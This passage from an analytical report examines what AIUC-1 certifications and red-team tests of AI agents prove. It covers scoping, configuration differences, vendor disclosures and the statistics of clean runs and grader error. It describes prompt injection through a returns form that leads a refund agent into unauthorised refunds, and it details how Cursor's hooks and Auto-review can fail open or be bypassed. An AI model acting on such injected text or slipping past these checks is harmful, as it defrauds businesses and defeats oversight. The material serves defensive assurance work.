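| Data access | The order under discussion | The logged-in customer's orders | Every booking, searchable by name |
| Approval rule | A member of staff pays every refund | A supervisor approves refunds above $200 | None |

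The testers attack the electronics retailer's configuration. In 12 of 400 attempts (3%), text planted in the returns form leads the agent to request a refund it shouldn't. This result carries over fairly well to the other two customers, because the weakness comes mainly from the model and the seller's instructions, which all three share. Each customer's own additions to the instructions could still raise or lower the rate.

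The weakness costs each business a different amount. At the retailer, a successful attacker can take up to $200 without involving a supervisor, so the average attack costs at most 3% of $200, or $6. At the ticket agency, the same calculation gives $60. At the stationery shop, the agent can only recommend a refund. If staff pay one in ten of the bad recommendations, at $30 each, the average attack costs 9 cents.

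The testers also try 400 times to get more than $200 without a supervisor. Every attempt fails because ordinary code in the payment service blocks it, whatever the agent requests. Another customer with the same rule could rely on this result after checking that the rule is on and that the agent has no other way to pay. The ticket agency can't rely on it because it has no such rule.

In a further 300 attempts, no tester sees another customer's order, because the agent's credentials open only the logged-in customer's account. The result should also hold for the stationery shop, whose agent has even narrower access. The ticket agency needs a new test because its agent can open every booking, and only the model's behaviour stops it from revealing one customer's details to another.

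Whether a result applies to another customer therefore depends on what produced it. If a limit in code stopped the attack, an engineer can check whether the other customer has the same limit. If the model refused, the refusal may have depended on any of the text in its context, so the other customer should repeat at least some of the attacks. Failures are also more likely than passes to apply to other customers. If an attack succeeds against the retailer, the other two have good reason to expect it to work on them until they have tested it.

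The seller could cut the number of tests by grouping customers whose agents have similar powers. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four classes by how much they can do alone and how closely people oversee them. The stationery shop's agent roughly fits the lowest class, where an agent can read and recommend but a person must make every change. The seller could then test one configuration from each class instead of thousands, although two agents in the same class can still have very different refund limits.

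### The operating envelope and material changes

An agent's configuration determines what it can do, while its operating envelope sets out what it is approved to do. AIUC includes in the envelope the agent's tasks, data, tools and limits, as well as the outside parties it may deal with, the actions that need a person's approval, how it must be monitored, and when problems must be escalated.

An agent's configuration can give it more power than the approved envelope allows. The ticket agency's managers may have approved refunds of up to $500, while the agent's payment credentials allow $2,000. Testers who attack only within the approved limit would miss the extra $1,500. They should attack the configuration as it is and report any power that exceeds the envelope, even if no attack managed to use it.

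AIUC's definition of a material change is broad. Besides changes that could affect risk or weaken a control, it covers any that could reasonably alter the envelope or how important the agent is to the institution. A change can therefore be material even if a later test finds that it made no difference. AIUC's list of examples is long, and it helps to sort them by who usually makes the change:

- The model's supplier may release a new version or alter its safety settings. A switch to another supplier or new fine-tuning belongs here too, although the seller often makes that decision.
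- The seller may edit prompts, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails. It may also change memory, autonomy, delegation to other agents, monitoring, logging, recovery arrangements or hosting.
- The customer may connect new data, tools or systems, widen permissions, or raise transaction limits and approval thresholds. It may also use the agent on a larger scale, in another country, for different people or for a new purpose.
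- Some changes are nobody's decision, such as new threats, an incident or near miss, declining performance, or the discovery of a capability that the agent had all along.

No single party sees every change. The seller may not know that a shop has raised its refund limit, and the shop may not know that the seller has rewritten the agent's instructions. If each of 3,000 shops makes one material change a year, there are about eight changes a day, and a tester who returns every quarter cannot keep up. AIUC advises matching each change to the risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals it affects. Raising the ticket agency's refund limit would call for new attacks on the refund tool, but probably not a new test of whether the agent invents facts about concerts.

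AIUC wants the Financial Stability Board's guidance to warn that a provider's certificates, attestations, model cards and system cards do not show that a particular use is properly configured. It also proposes that each institution check its own use, with an independent review where appropriate.

The warning applies to AIUC's own certificate in many cases. AIUC says AIUC-1 covers identified agentic systems, and describes its tests as an external evaluation of the deployed system. The tested and deployed systems can be the same when a bank certifies an agent it built for itself, but if a seller has 3,000 customers, the testers never saw most of the deployed systems. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, had its own agents tested, but the insurance it advertises based on those tests covers agents that its customers deploy.

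Customers can share a complete test instead of each paying for their own. AIUC recommends that providers disclose information consistently and give notice of changes, and that institutions pool some of their assurance work. For example, ten ticket agencies with nearly the same configuration could split the cost of one thorough test, then check their remaining differences themselves.

### The objection that the seller chooses the scope

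In April 2026, Zeltser objected that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, which leaves the seller to decide what counts as one and which one to certify. The seller also chooses the tools, data flows and deployment context. In the example with rates of 1%, 4% and 20%, a seller that knew its weak points could submit the 1% configuration without lying.

This kind of discretion also exists outside AIUC-1. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Supkis Cheek describes a "scope negotiation" in which the seller considers its own AI risks before an examination, and this later helps determine which criteria apply. Sellers can also pay for help with this process. One consultancy advertises on AWS Marketplace that it will draft the scoping document for an AIUC-1 audit, including the agent's configuration and any optional controls the client wants. The advertisement is evidence that the service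 is on sale, but not that many sellers buy it.

The seller has to be involved because nobody else knows the product as well, but the auditor has some opportunity to object. Sensiba starts an engagement by defining the product or agent, identifying the people responsible and reviewing the system's architecture. An auditor who has seen the architecture could notice that the proposed scope leaves out the payment tool. The auditor might not insist on including it, though, because the seller chooses the auditor.

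AIUC's documents from July 2026 answer part of the objection. They define an AI agent, but AIUC offered that definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, and it is not in the AIUC-1 requirements. AIUC matches the requirements to what an agent can do, so a seller that submits an agent with a refund tool should not be able to drop the tests of tool calls.

Most of the objection still stands, because none of the 51 active requirements specifies which configuration the testers must attack or obliges a seller to show that its choice resembles what customers use. AIUC recommends that assurance records identify the configuration and the operating envelope, but that advice concerns financial institutions' own records. Control E017.3 covers documents that divide responsibility between the provider of a platform and the company that deploys it. A shop could learn from them which settings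 it must get right, but they are optional.

Zeltser advises finding out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope mentions only "the agent", Zeltser thinks the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

### Common Criteria and Windows NT

Computer security has dealt with the same problem for decades. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), calls what is being evaluated the target of evaluation. This may be all or part of a product, together with its setup instructions. A document called the security target describes it and states the security requirements, the threats and the assumptions about its environment.

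Common Criteria also covers products with many settings, which must meet the requirements in every configuration their instructions allow. A flexible product would rarely pass on those terms, so sellers write special instructions that rule out the risky options. The remaining settings are called the evaluated configuration. A customer who switches on an excluded feature has left that configuration and can no longer rely on the certificate.

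The seller still has a lot of influence because it normally writes the security target. A protection profile can limit that influence. It is a shared set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and a government or user group can write it without reference to any particular seller's product. A protection profile for refund agents might require every agent to have a working payment tool during the test, so that no seller could pass by leaving it out.

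Windows NT is the usual example of a certification whose tested configuration differed from the one many customers used. In 1995, version 3.5 of Microsoft's operating system received a C2 rating under the US government's earlier evaluation scheme, known as the Orange Book. C2 required individual logins, control over who could open which files, and a record of security events. The evaluation covered a machine with no network connection, although many organisations bought Windows NT to run networks. The rating was accurate for the configuration tested, but it did not cover networked use. Microsoft obtained a C2 rating for a networked configuration only in 1999, with version 4.0.

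Testing a refund agent without its payment service would repeat the mistake. The comparison is limited, however, because software evaluated in 1995 stayed fixed until its owner installed an update, while the supplier of a hosted model can replace it overnight without the customer doing anything. A scope statement for an agent therefore has to cover changes as well as settings.

### What a scope statement should contain

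Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* includes a sample scope statement for a management-system certificate. The statement gives the company's role as an AI provider, its platform name and location, and the version and date of the document that lists the applicable controls. That is enough detail to certify how a company manages AI. But the statement includes no model version, tools or permissions, so a buyer could not use one like it to tell whether a red team had attacked the buyer's kind of agent.

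Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that even a rigorous evaluation can be of little use if its authors report it selectively or obscurely. Drawing on published research, interviews and governance frameworks, they propose that each evaluation come with a card setting out six types of context. For an agent, the context should include the nine parts in the inventory above, the reason for choosing that configuration, and the changes that would take a customer outside the scope. An invented statement for the refund agent might read:

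> The certificate covers Refund Agent 4.2 in web chat, but not on the phone line. Testers attacked it from 3 to 21 August 2026 in a copy of the live service with the same payment limits. It ran on one fixed model version and version 37 of the seller's instructions, with the standard input filter on. It read returns forms and the logged-in customer's orders, using credentials that opened no other account. It could refund up to the value of an order, and a supervisor had to approve refunds above $200. Testers cleared its memory after each conversation. These are the seller's recommended settings, which 41% of customers use. Customers stay within scope if they lower the refund limit or send more refunds to a supervisor, but not if they add a tool, raise a limit or widen access to data. The seller will tell customers before it changes the model or the instructions.

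The ticket agency could see from this that its configuration falls outside the scope on refunds, approvals and data access. Other buyers would also learn from the 41% figure that most customers do not use the tested settings.

The statement above contains little that would help an attacker, except perhaps the $200 threshold. A seller might still object to publishing such detail, since under requirement B003 of AIUC-1, companies should avoid disclosing technical information that would make them easier to target. The seller could leave the threshold out of the public version and give it, along with the full inventory, to buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

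## What certified companies have disclosed

Cursor, Lovable, Intercom, UiPath, ElevenLabs and Fieldguide have all announced AIUC-1 certificates. None of the announcements is as detailed as the invented scope statement for the refund agent, although Cursor's comes closest. Like a medical case report, each announcement describes a single case. The company that wrote it has a stake in how that case looks, and companies that failed presumably don't publish one. The six announcements therefore can't show how often agents pass, but they do show how much a buyer can learn from a public certificate.

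### Cursor's tested configuration

Cursor's coding agent reads a company's source code, edits it and runs commands. It can work in an editor on the developer's computer or as a "cloud agent" on a separate machine. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that testers attacked the agent in both forms, using a "representative enterprise configuration". They tested safeguards in the model and three that customers can adjust (rules, hooks and Auto-review). Moras says Cursor passed after two rounds and several thousand scenarios, but doesn't list the settings, so customers who want to compare their own set-up have to start from Cursor's manual.

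A rule in Cursor is text that the customer writes, such as "never put a password in the code". Cursor places it at the start of the model's context, which influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule. There are no rules by default. Cursor's *Rules* states that administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can write rules for all their staff, but staff can switch these off unless an administrator enforces them. The same page warns customers not to rely on AI guidance as their only security control.

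A hook is a script that runs at a set point in the agent's work, such as just before a command, and can block what the agent is about to do. Most hooks are ordinary code, so the model can't use persuasive text to get past them. Customers have to write hooks themselves or install them from other companies. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the agent's action goes ahead by default if a hook crashes or takes too long. For hooks that matter to security, customers can have the action blocked instead. Hooks stored in a developer's personal settings don't run in cloud agents, and no hooks run while a cloud agent is still exploring the code in a read-only environment.

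Cursor's *Run Modes* describes how Auto-review controls which of the agent's commands, web requests and calls to outside tools may run without a person's approval. Actions on the customer's approved list run immediately. Other commands run, where possible, in a sandbox that limits the files and websites they can reach. A small AI model reviews the remaining actions. If it blocks one, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

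Auto-review has been the recommended default since 29 May 2026, but only for agents on the user's own computer. Cloud agents never ask for approval. If that was already true during the test, the cloud agents must have passed without Auto-review, and local and cloud agents were tested with different safeguards.

A company can also disable Auto-review by accident. Cursor lets enterprises restrict which AI models their staff use, and blocking Claude 4.5 Haiku can disable Auto-review even where administrators have allowed it. Users can also switch to Auto-review without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about a pre-ticked box that moved anyone who approved a single command without unticking it from the stricter Allowlist mode to Auto-review. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, conceded that the box wasn't clear enough about consent.

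### What customers with other settings can infer

The testers evaluated Cursor's protections together, so the pass doesn't show what each one contributed. In a hypothetical test of 3,000 attacks, 100 might get past the model, with Auto-review stopping 70 of them and hooks stopping the other 30. Cursor would pass with no successful attacks, but a customer without hooks would be open to 30 attacks, and a customer without hooks or Auto-review would be open to all 100. Cursor could have published the same announcement if the model had stopped all 3,000 by itself.

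A customer that has written no rules or hooks should therefore treat the pass as a result for a different configuration from its own. It could ask Cursor for the rules and hooks that the testers used and install them.

Switching off Auto-review can make the agent safer or more dangerous, depending on what replaces it. In Allowlist mode with an empty list, a person has to approve every command, which is stricter than Auto-review if that person reads the commands. Run Everything mode has no sandbox and no review, and the pass is very weak evidence about which commands the agent would run in it.

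In *Auto-review Run Mode*, a forum post announcing the feature, Cursor calls the safeguard "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends Allowlist to anyone who needs strict control. This is consistent with a pass, because a reviewer that makes occasional mistakes could get through several thousand scenarios without making a serious one, especially if other safeguards caught some of the attacks first.

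On 1 October 2026, after the announcement, Cursor also added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project folder. By default, the agent can still read those files without asking. Customers who choose the new setting are probably safer than they would be with the tested configuration, but they can't learn how much safer from the original certificate.

### Lovable, Intercom, UiPath, ElevenLabs and Fieldguide

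Lovable's agent builds whole applications from plain-language requests, mostly for people who don't write code. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, reports that the company went through "75 agent risks and 51 requirements" with an accredited auditor. The standard has 51 active requirements, so that figure is not specific to Lovable.

In May 2026, before the audit, Lovable and AIUC introduced a white paper on certifying coding agents. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026) points out that these agents write software that handles real users' data, so a flaw in the code is an immediate security problem. A test therefore has to cover both how the agent behaves and whether the software it writes is secure. The certification announcement does not report separate results for the two.

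The Next Web's *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* reports that Lovable also introduced a security page for every app its customers publish. The page takes its list of active controls directly from the app. Unlike the certificate, it describes a particular customer's configuration, but it covers only the finished app. The article calls a quarterly red team "a snapshot rather than a guarantee".

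Intercom sells Fin, a customer-service agent much like the retailer's. Intercom says it is certified as a company and that the same rigour "extends to Fin", which leaves it a little unclear how far the certification covers the product. It refers to quarterly testing across more than a thousand scenarios, while *Sunday Edition #13*, a Fin newsletter, gives the number as "thousands". The first figure describes testing for certified organisations in general, so it may not be the number of attacks run on Fin.

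In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public register, to make a provider's agents easier to assess. The AIUC-1 entry in the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* has a date, a version number and a general description of the standard, but doesn't name the certified product.

UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, names the three products tested as IXP (for document extraction), Agents and Autopilot. Testers ran more than 2,000 scenarios across them, or about 670 per product if divided equally. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, by the company's security chief, adds that red-teamers took part but doesn't break down the total.

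ElevenLabs gives the most exact count, reporting 5,835 tests of its voice agents across 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category on average. The company presents this as confirmation that the agents are robust, but the figure measures how much testing was done, and a weak agent could have faced just as many tests. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category, but ElevenLabs has not included them on either page.

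Limebear also treats its customers' agents as separate products. It says that customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met and can then seek their own certificates. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, did this in four weeks for an agent that answers enquiries about homes.

Fieldguide's agents help accountants with audits. Fieldguide (2026) names the product and the auditor, but the phrase "thousands of adversarial scenarios" again describes certification in general. In a guide for buyers, Fieldguide recommends testing "the specific agent configuration in production" under conditions that match the buyer's work. The company says its own certificate is scoped to audit and advisory work but does not describe the configuration.

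The table lists these disclosures. The ElevenLabs date comes from a copy of the press release, ElevenLabs (2026). Moras's announcement has no date, but it mentions Auto-review and describes two ISO certifications as unfinished. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026), a record of changes to Cursor's security page, shows that Cursor held both by 27 August. "Not stated" means only that these public pages don't give the information, which a confidential report may contain.

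| | Cursor | Lovable | Intercom | UiPath | ElevenLabs | Fieldguide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and surfaces | Coding agent: editor, cloud agents and possibly others | Coding platform; surfaces not stated | Fin; surfaces not stated | IXP, Agents and Autopilot; surfaces not stated | Voice agents | Field Agents; surfaces not stated |
| Configuration | "Representative enterprise configuration" with rules, hooks and Auto-review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
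| Model versions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of scenarios | Several thousand, in two rounds | Not stated | More than 1,000 (general description) | More than 2,000 | 5,835 tests | Thousands (general description) |
| Tester | Unnamed evaluators | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed third parties | AIUC (general description) | Not stated |
| Auditor | Schellman | Accredited but unnamed | Independent but unnamed | Schellman | Not stated | Schellman |
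| Date of announcement | Between 29 May and 27 August 2026 | 22 July 2026 | Undated; register entry of 11 January 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| Results published | Pass; details in the trust portal | Certified | Certified | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Exclusions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The missing model versions matter most for Cursor because its customers can choose among several models, and a pass with one model is weaker evidence about another.

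The counts are hard to compare because some companies count scenarios, while others count tests or evaluations. No company says how often the testers repeated each attack. The announcements are reasonable evidence that testing took place and, in most cases, of which product the testers attacked, but they are poor evidence of how well the product did, because sellers may fix what the testers find. Moras doesn't say whether Cursor's first round uncovered serious failures that the company fixed before the second, or whether both rounds went smoothly.

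### What laboratories publish about similar safeguards

AI laboratories publish system cards, documents that describe a particular model and its safety tests. None of the six certification announcements identifies the model. The laboratories also publish material about safeguards in their own coding agents, and some of it is more specific than the announcements.

OpenAI has described how a reviewer similar to Cursor's works in its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings.

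Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another such safeguard. Anthropic lists the subscription plans on which auto mode is the default and reports that, in its own testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. It also says it will email enterprise administrators before changing their default. A buyer can use this information to work out whether the safeguard is likely to be on.

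Cursor has also published operating figures, though not in its certification announcement. Its blog post on Auto-review reported that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats in that mode involve at least one interruption. OpenAI's snapshot works out to about 1% blocked. The two block rates don't show that Cursor's reviewer is four times as strict, because the reviewers check different actions. They also don't measure resistance to attack, since a reviewer might block few actions because few are dangerous or because it misses the dangerous ones.

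The laboratories are also reporting on their own products, so buyers can choose between detailed figures from the seller and a pass without figures from an outside assessor. The assessor's figures would be more useful than either, and Limebear says certified companies receive them in the audit report.

### The dispute over publishing results

The strongest reason to keep a red-team report confidential is that it may contain working attacks. Even after the seller fixes a weakness, some customers may run an older version, and a small variation on the attack may still succeed. Under requirement B003 of AIUC-1, companies should limit the public release of information such as system configurations and performance metrics, two of the facts most obviously missing from the announcements. Under B001, they should also restrict access to their test records.

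Companies normally share security reports confidentially. OpenAI provides its SOC 2 report on request, and Cursor does the same with its AIUC-1 report. Cursor typically grants access to security documents within one business day, according to its *Security and compliance documents*. A seller might also argue that the public would misread the figures, since a company that honestly reported a 2% attack success rate could lose business to a rival that reported nothing.

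Most of the facts that companies have not disclosed would be of little use to an attacker. Cursor's public manual names the models that review commands, lists the websites that sandboxed commands can reach by default, and explains that an action normally goes ahead when a hook fails. An attacker would learn far more from these details than from the date of a test or the number of scenarios tested. Attackers can also often buy the product and experiment on it.

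Confidentiality also disadvantages buyers. Each buyer sees one report at a time, usually without permission to share it, so outsiders can't compare products or notice when a pass meant very little. AIUC acknowledges part of this problem. It told the Financial Stability Board that the scope, testing methods, findings and limitations of independent assurance should be transparent when a financial institution relies on it. AIUC also suggests giving boards, auditors and technical staff different levels of detail from the same evidence.

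Some organisations publish full audit reports. METR, which evaluates AI models, has posted its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) on its website. This is only a partial precedent, because a type 1 report assesses the design of controls on a given date and doesn't list successful attacks.

There is a convincing case for keeping attack transcripts and unrepaired weaknesses secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the product's scope, model version, test dates, number of attempts and main settings. Success rates by risk category are a harder case because they might show an attacker which category to try first, but that seems a small risk to accept so that buyers can see how the product did. Sellers should publish these rates with the configuration and the grading rules.

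### Questions for the seller

Intercom gives buyers good advice in Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry on its product site: ask for the report and not just the badge. The report should contain the evaluation results as well as the auditor's attestation. A buyer could take these questions to the seller, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary:

- **Which products and surfaces did the testers attack, and which did they leave out?** "Our platform" is too vague if the platform includes a chat agent, a phone agent and a tool for building more agents.
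- **Which settings differed from ours?** The seller should compare the tested configuration with the buyer's actual settings, including its tools and permissions.
- **Which safeguards would we have to set up ourselves?** If the testers used custom rules or scripts, the buyer should ask for copies.
- **What happened with each optional safeguard switched off?** If nobody tested this, the buyer should assume that it needs all of them.
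- **Which model version did the testers use, and do we get the same one?** If customers can choose the model, the buyer should ask for results with the one its staff will use.
- **How many attacks succeeded before repairs, and how many afterwards?** The answer should give the number of scenarios and the number of attempts at each, separately for each risk category.
- **Who graded the attempts, and what counted as a failure?** The grader should have checked the agent's tool calls as well as its replies.
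- **Which weaknesses remain open?** The buyer needs to know who accepted each one and whether that decision makes sense for its own use.
- **What did the latest quarterly test find, and which version of AIUC-1 did it use?** The seller should also list the changes it has made to the product since.

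## What a number of passed tests can prove

Suppose the refund agent's seller tells the retailer that testers made 5,000 attacks and none succeeded. The retailer can use school mathematics to work out how often the agent could still fail. The result depends on assumptions that red-team tests often don't meet, so it is less reassuring than it first looks.

### The limit after a clean run

Let *p* be the chance that one attack succeeds. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every attack, that the attacks are independent (the result of one does not change the chance that another succeeds), and that the grader makes no mistakes. The agent then resists one attack with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

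The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper limit. It satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 5,000 clean tests the limit is 0.06%, so the agent could fail up to about 600 times in a million similar attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect.

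The true rate may be well below the limit, or zero. It may also be higher, since an agent that fails 0.06% of attacks still passes every test in a run one time in 20. The table's figures are from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of the security company APIsec.

| True failure rate | Chance that 5,000 tests find nothing | Tests needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
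|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60.7% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.1% | About 300,000 |

A few thousand tests are therefore plenty for finding common failures but far too few for finding rare ones. They also provide less evidence about each type of risk than about all of them together. If testers spread 5,000 attacks evenly over 14 risk categories, each category gets about 357, and its own limit is 0.84%.

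The calculation is also valid only if the seller reports every round. Suppose an agent fails 0.06% of attacks, and after each round with a failure the seller makes a repair that has no effect. The chance of at least one clean round in ten is about 40%. A retailer that saw only the clean round wouldn't know about the others, so it should ask how many rounds there were and what changed between them.

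### Attacks from the same family

Testers can produce thousands of attacks by rewording a much smaller number of ideas. Suppose the 5,000 prompts come from 50 families of 100, and the prompts in each family either all succeed or all fail. Once the testers have tried one prompt from a family, the other 99 add no information. The testers therefore have only 50 independent results, so the limit rises from 0.06% to 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

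Real attacks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, normally from 0 to 1. With 100 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The 5,000 tests are then worth about 459, for a limit of roughly 0.65%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends reporting a model of the clustering as well. There is a further difficulty with a clean run, which has no variation in its results from which to estimate *ρ*. The testers have to take it from an earlier round or assume a value.

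Repeating a prompt creates a similar problem. For its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and counted four cases in which the model gave a worse answer than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not a rate per response, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

Skilled human attackers produce even fewer independent results. If an expert sends 100 messages and adjusts each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need another tester, or the same method restarted from scratch.

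Even with independent results, the margin of error depends on whether the retailer wants to know about these particular prompts or about all prompts like them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need larger margins of error because the testers could have picked other questions. A retailer nearly always wants to know about the wider population, since thieves won't use only the testers' wording.

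### Attackers who try again

A thief can open a new chat after each refusal. If every independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The testers' clean run of 5,000 attempts can't rule out a success rate at the 0.06% limit. By the same formula, an attacker who also made 5,000 attempts would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

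However, an average failure rate isn't enough to predict how often repeated attacks will succeed. Suppose two agents both fail 0.5% of attempts across 200 scenarios. On the first agent, attacks succeed 0.5% of the time in every scenario. On the second, they always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 199. After 100 attempts at each scenario, attackers would have broken about 39% of scenarios on the first agent but still only 0.5% on the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own chance of success and models how those chances vary.

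Attempts may also depend on one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, notes that as attempts accumulate, results differ between near-duplicates, fresh variations and attacks adapted to earlier replies. It recommends choosing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the success rate at each.

When an attack has several stages, what the tests can prove depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated this effect for dangerous tasks that an AI agent might complete. In their example, a task has four stages, and testers record ten failures and no successes at each. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports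 that claim for up to 169 attempts by their main formula. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports it for only ten attempts.

The arithmetic would also apply to a refund fraud carried out in stages, such as finding an order number, passing an identity check and then getting the refund. A product that remembers earlier conversations might let the thief keep some progress between attempts. The calculation still assumes that no stage is easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

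### When the grader is wrong

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask, when a trial finds no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question for a red-team test is how accurate the grader is. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless results it correctly passes.

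As in the earlier grading example, false alarms can outnumber real failures. If the grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the true failure rate is 1%, the 5,000 attacks produce 139 flags, of which 40 are real failures and 99 are false alarms. The grader misses another ten failures, and the measured failure rate is 2.8%.

If the testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

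true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 1%. But when failures are rare, small errors in the inputs can change the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity were 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be 0.36%, and at 98.5% it would be 1.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak graders, whose sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1.

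The error rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled, and those people also need rules. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that some red-teaming practitioners hired online workers to check results while others used students or colleagues, with no common criteria for choosing them.

Grader errors also affect what a run with no reported failures can prove. A grader with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 100 of 5,000 harmless results, so a report of no failures suggests that somebody reviewed the flags and dismissed them, or that the grader rarely flags anything. If reviewers dismissed only false alarms, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* divided by the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. For 5,000 tests, that limit is 0.075% if the grader catches 80% of failures and 0.3% if it catches 20%.

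### How well model graders perform

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) probably reports the most useful experiment for judging tests of agents. Ghafouri copied correct records of agents working with simulated hospital files and planted one error in each copy, such as a tenfold change in a dose. Six models then graded the originals and the 416 faulty copies.

Given only the agent's final answer, the grader models flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. With the full record, including the hospital system's responses, their sensitivity ranged from 71% to 96% and their false-alarm rate from 1% to 14%. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest grader's warnings would be correct.

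Ordinary code caught some errors that other graders missed. The original test's automatic grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, while a stricter set of coded rules caught every one. Together, those rules and a majority vote of the six models caught 97% of the planted errors. The tasks were short and the errors artificial, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the experiment supports grading a refund agent by its payment records as well as its chat.

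A grader can also record a failure that doesn't affect the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's own food-ordering agent. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check passed those too. The company had set the check to fail only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, and had never connected it to the model's quality scores. This is one company's product, but the mistake would be easy to repeat, and the correction formula can't recover the true rate from a check that never reports a failure.

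Attacks can make grading harder by producing strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one model grader had already flagged as harmful. People agreed with the flag for only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other graders did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. An attack that tries many variations and keeps the best seemed strongest, but ranked last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the study is good evidence about false alarms and much weaker evidence about missed failures. This selection probably also made the graders' task unusually hard, since it left out the obvious refusals.

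Other studies show that the direction of the error varies. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), human experts checked 270 responses and found 26 violations that the model grader had missed. A similar check of 500 responses in *SARSteer* (2025) found three missed violations and 43 false alarms. Most model graders read text, and its style can affect the grade. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in style could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points.

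A grader's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting violent content. A seller therefore can't assume that a grader's accuracy on a published test of violent content will hold for an agent that advises bank customers. People need to check a sample of that agent's own results, including some the grader passed.

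### Whether two success rates measure the same thing

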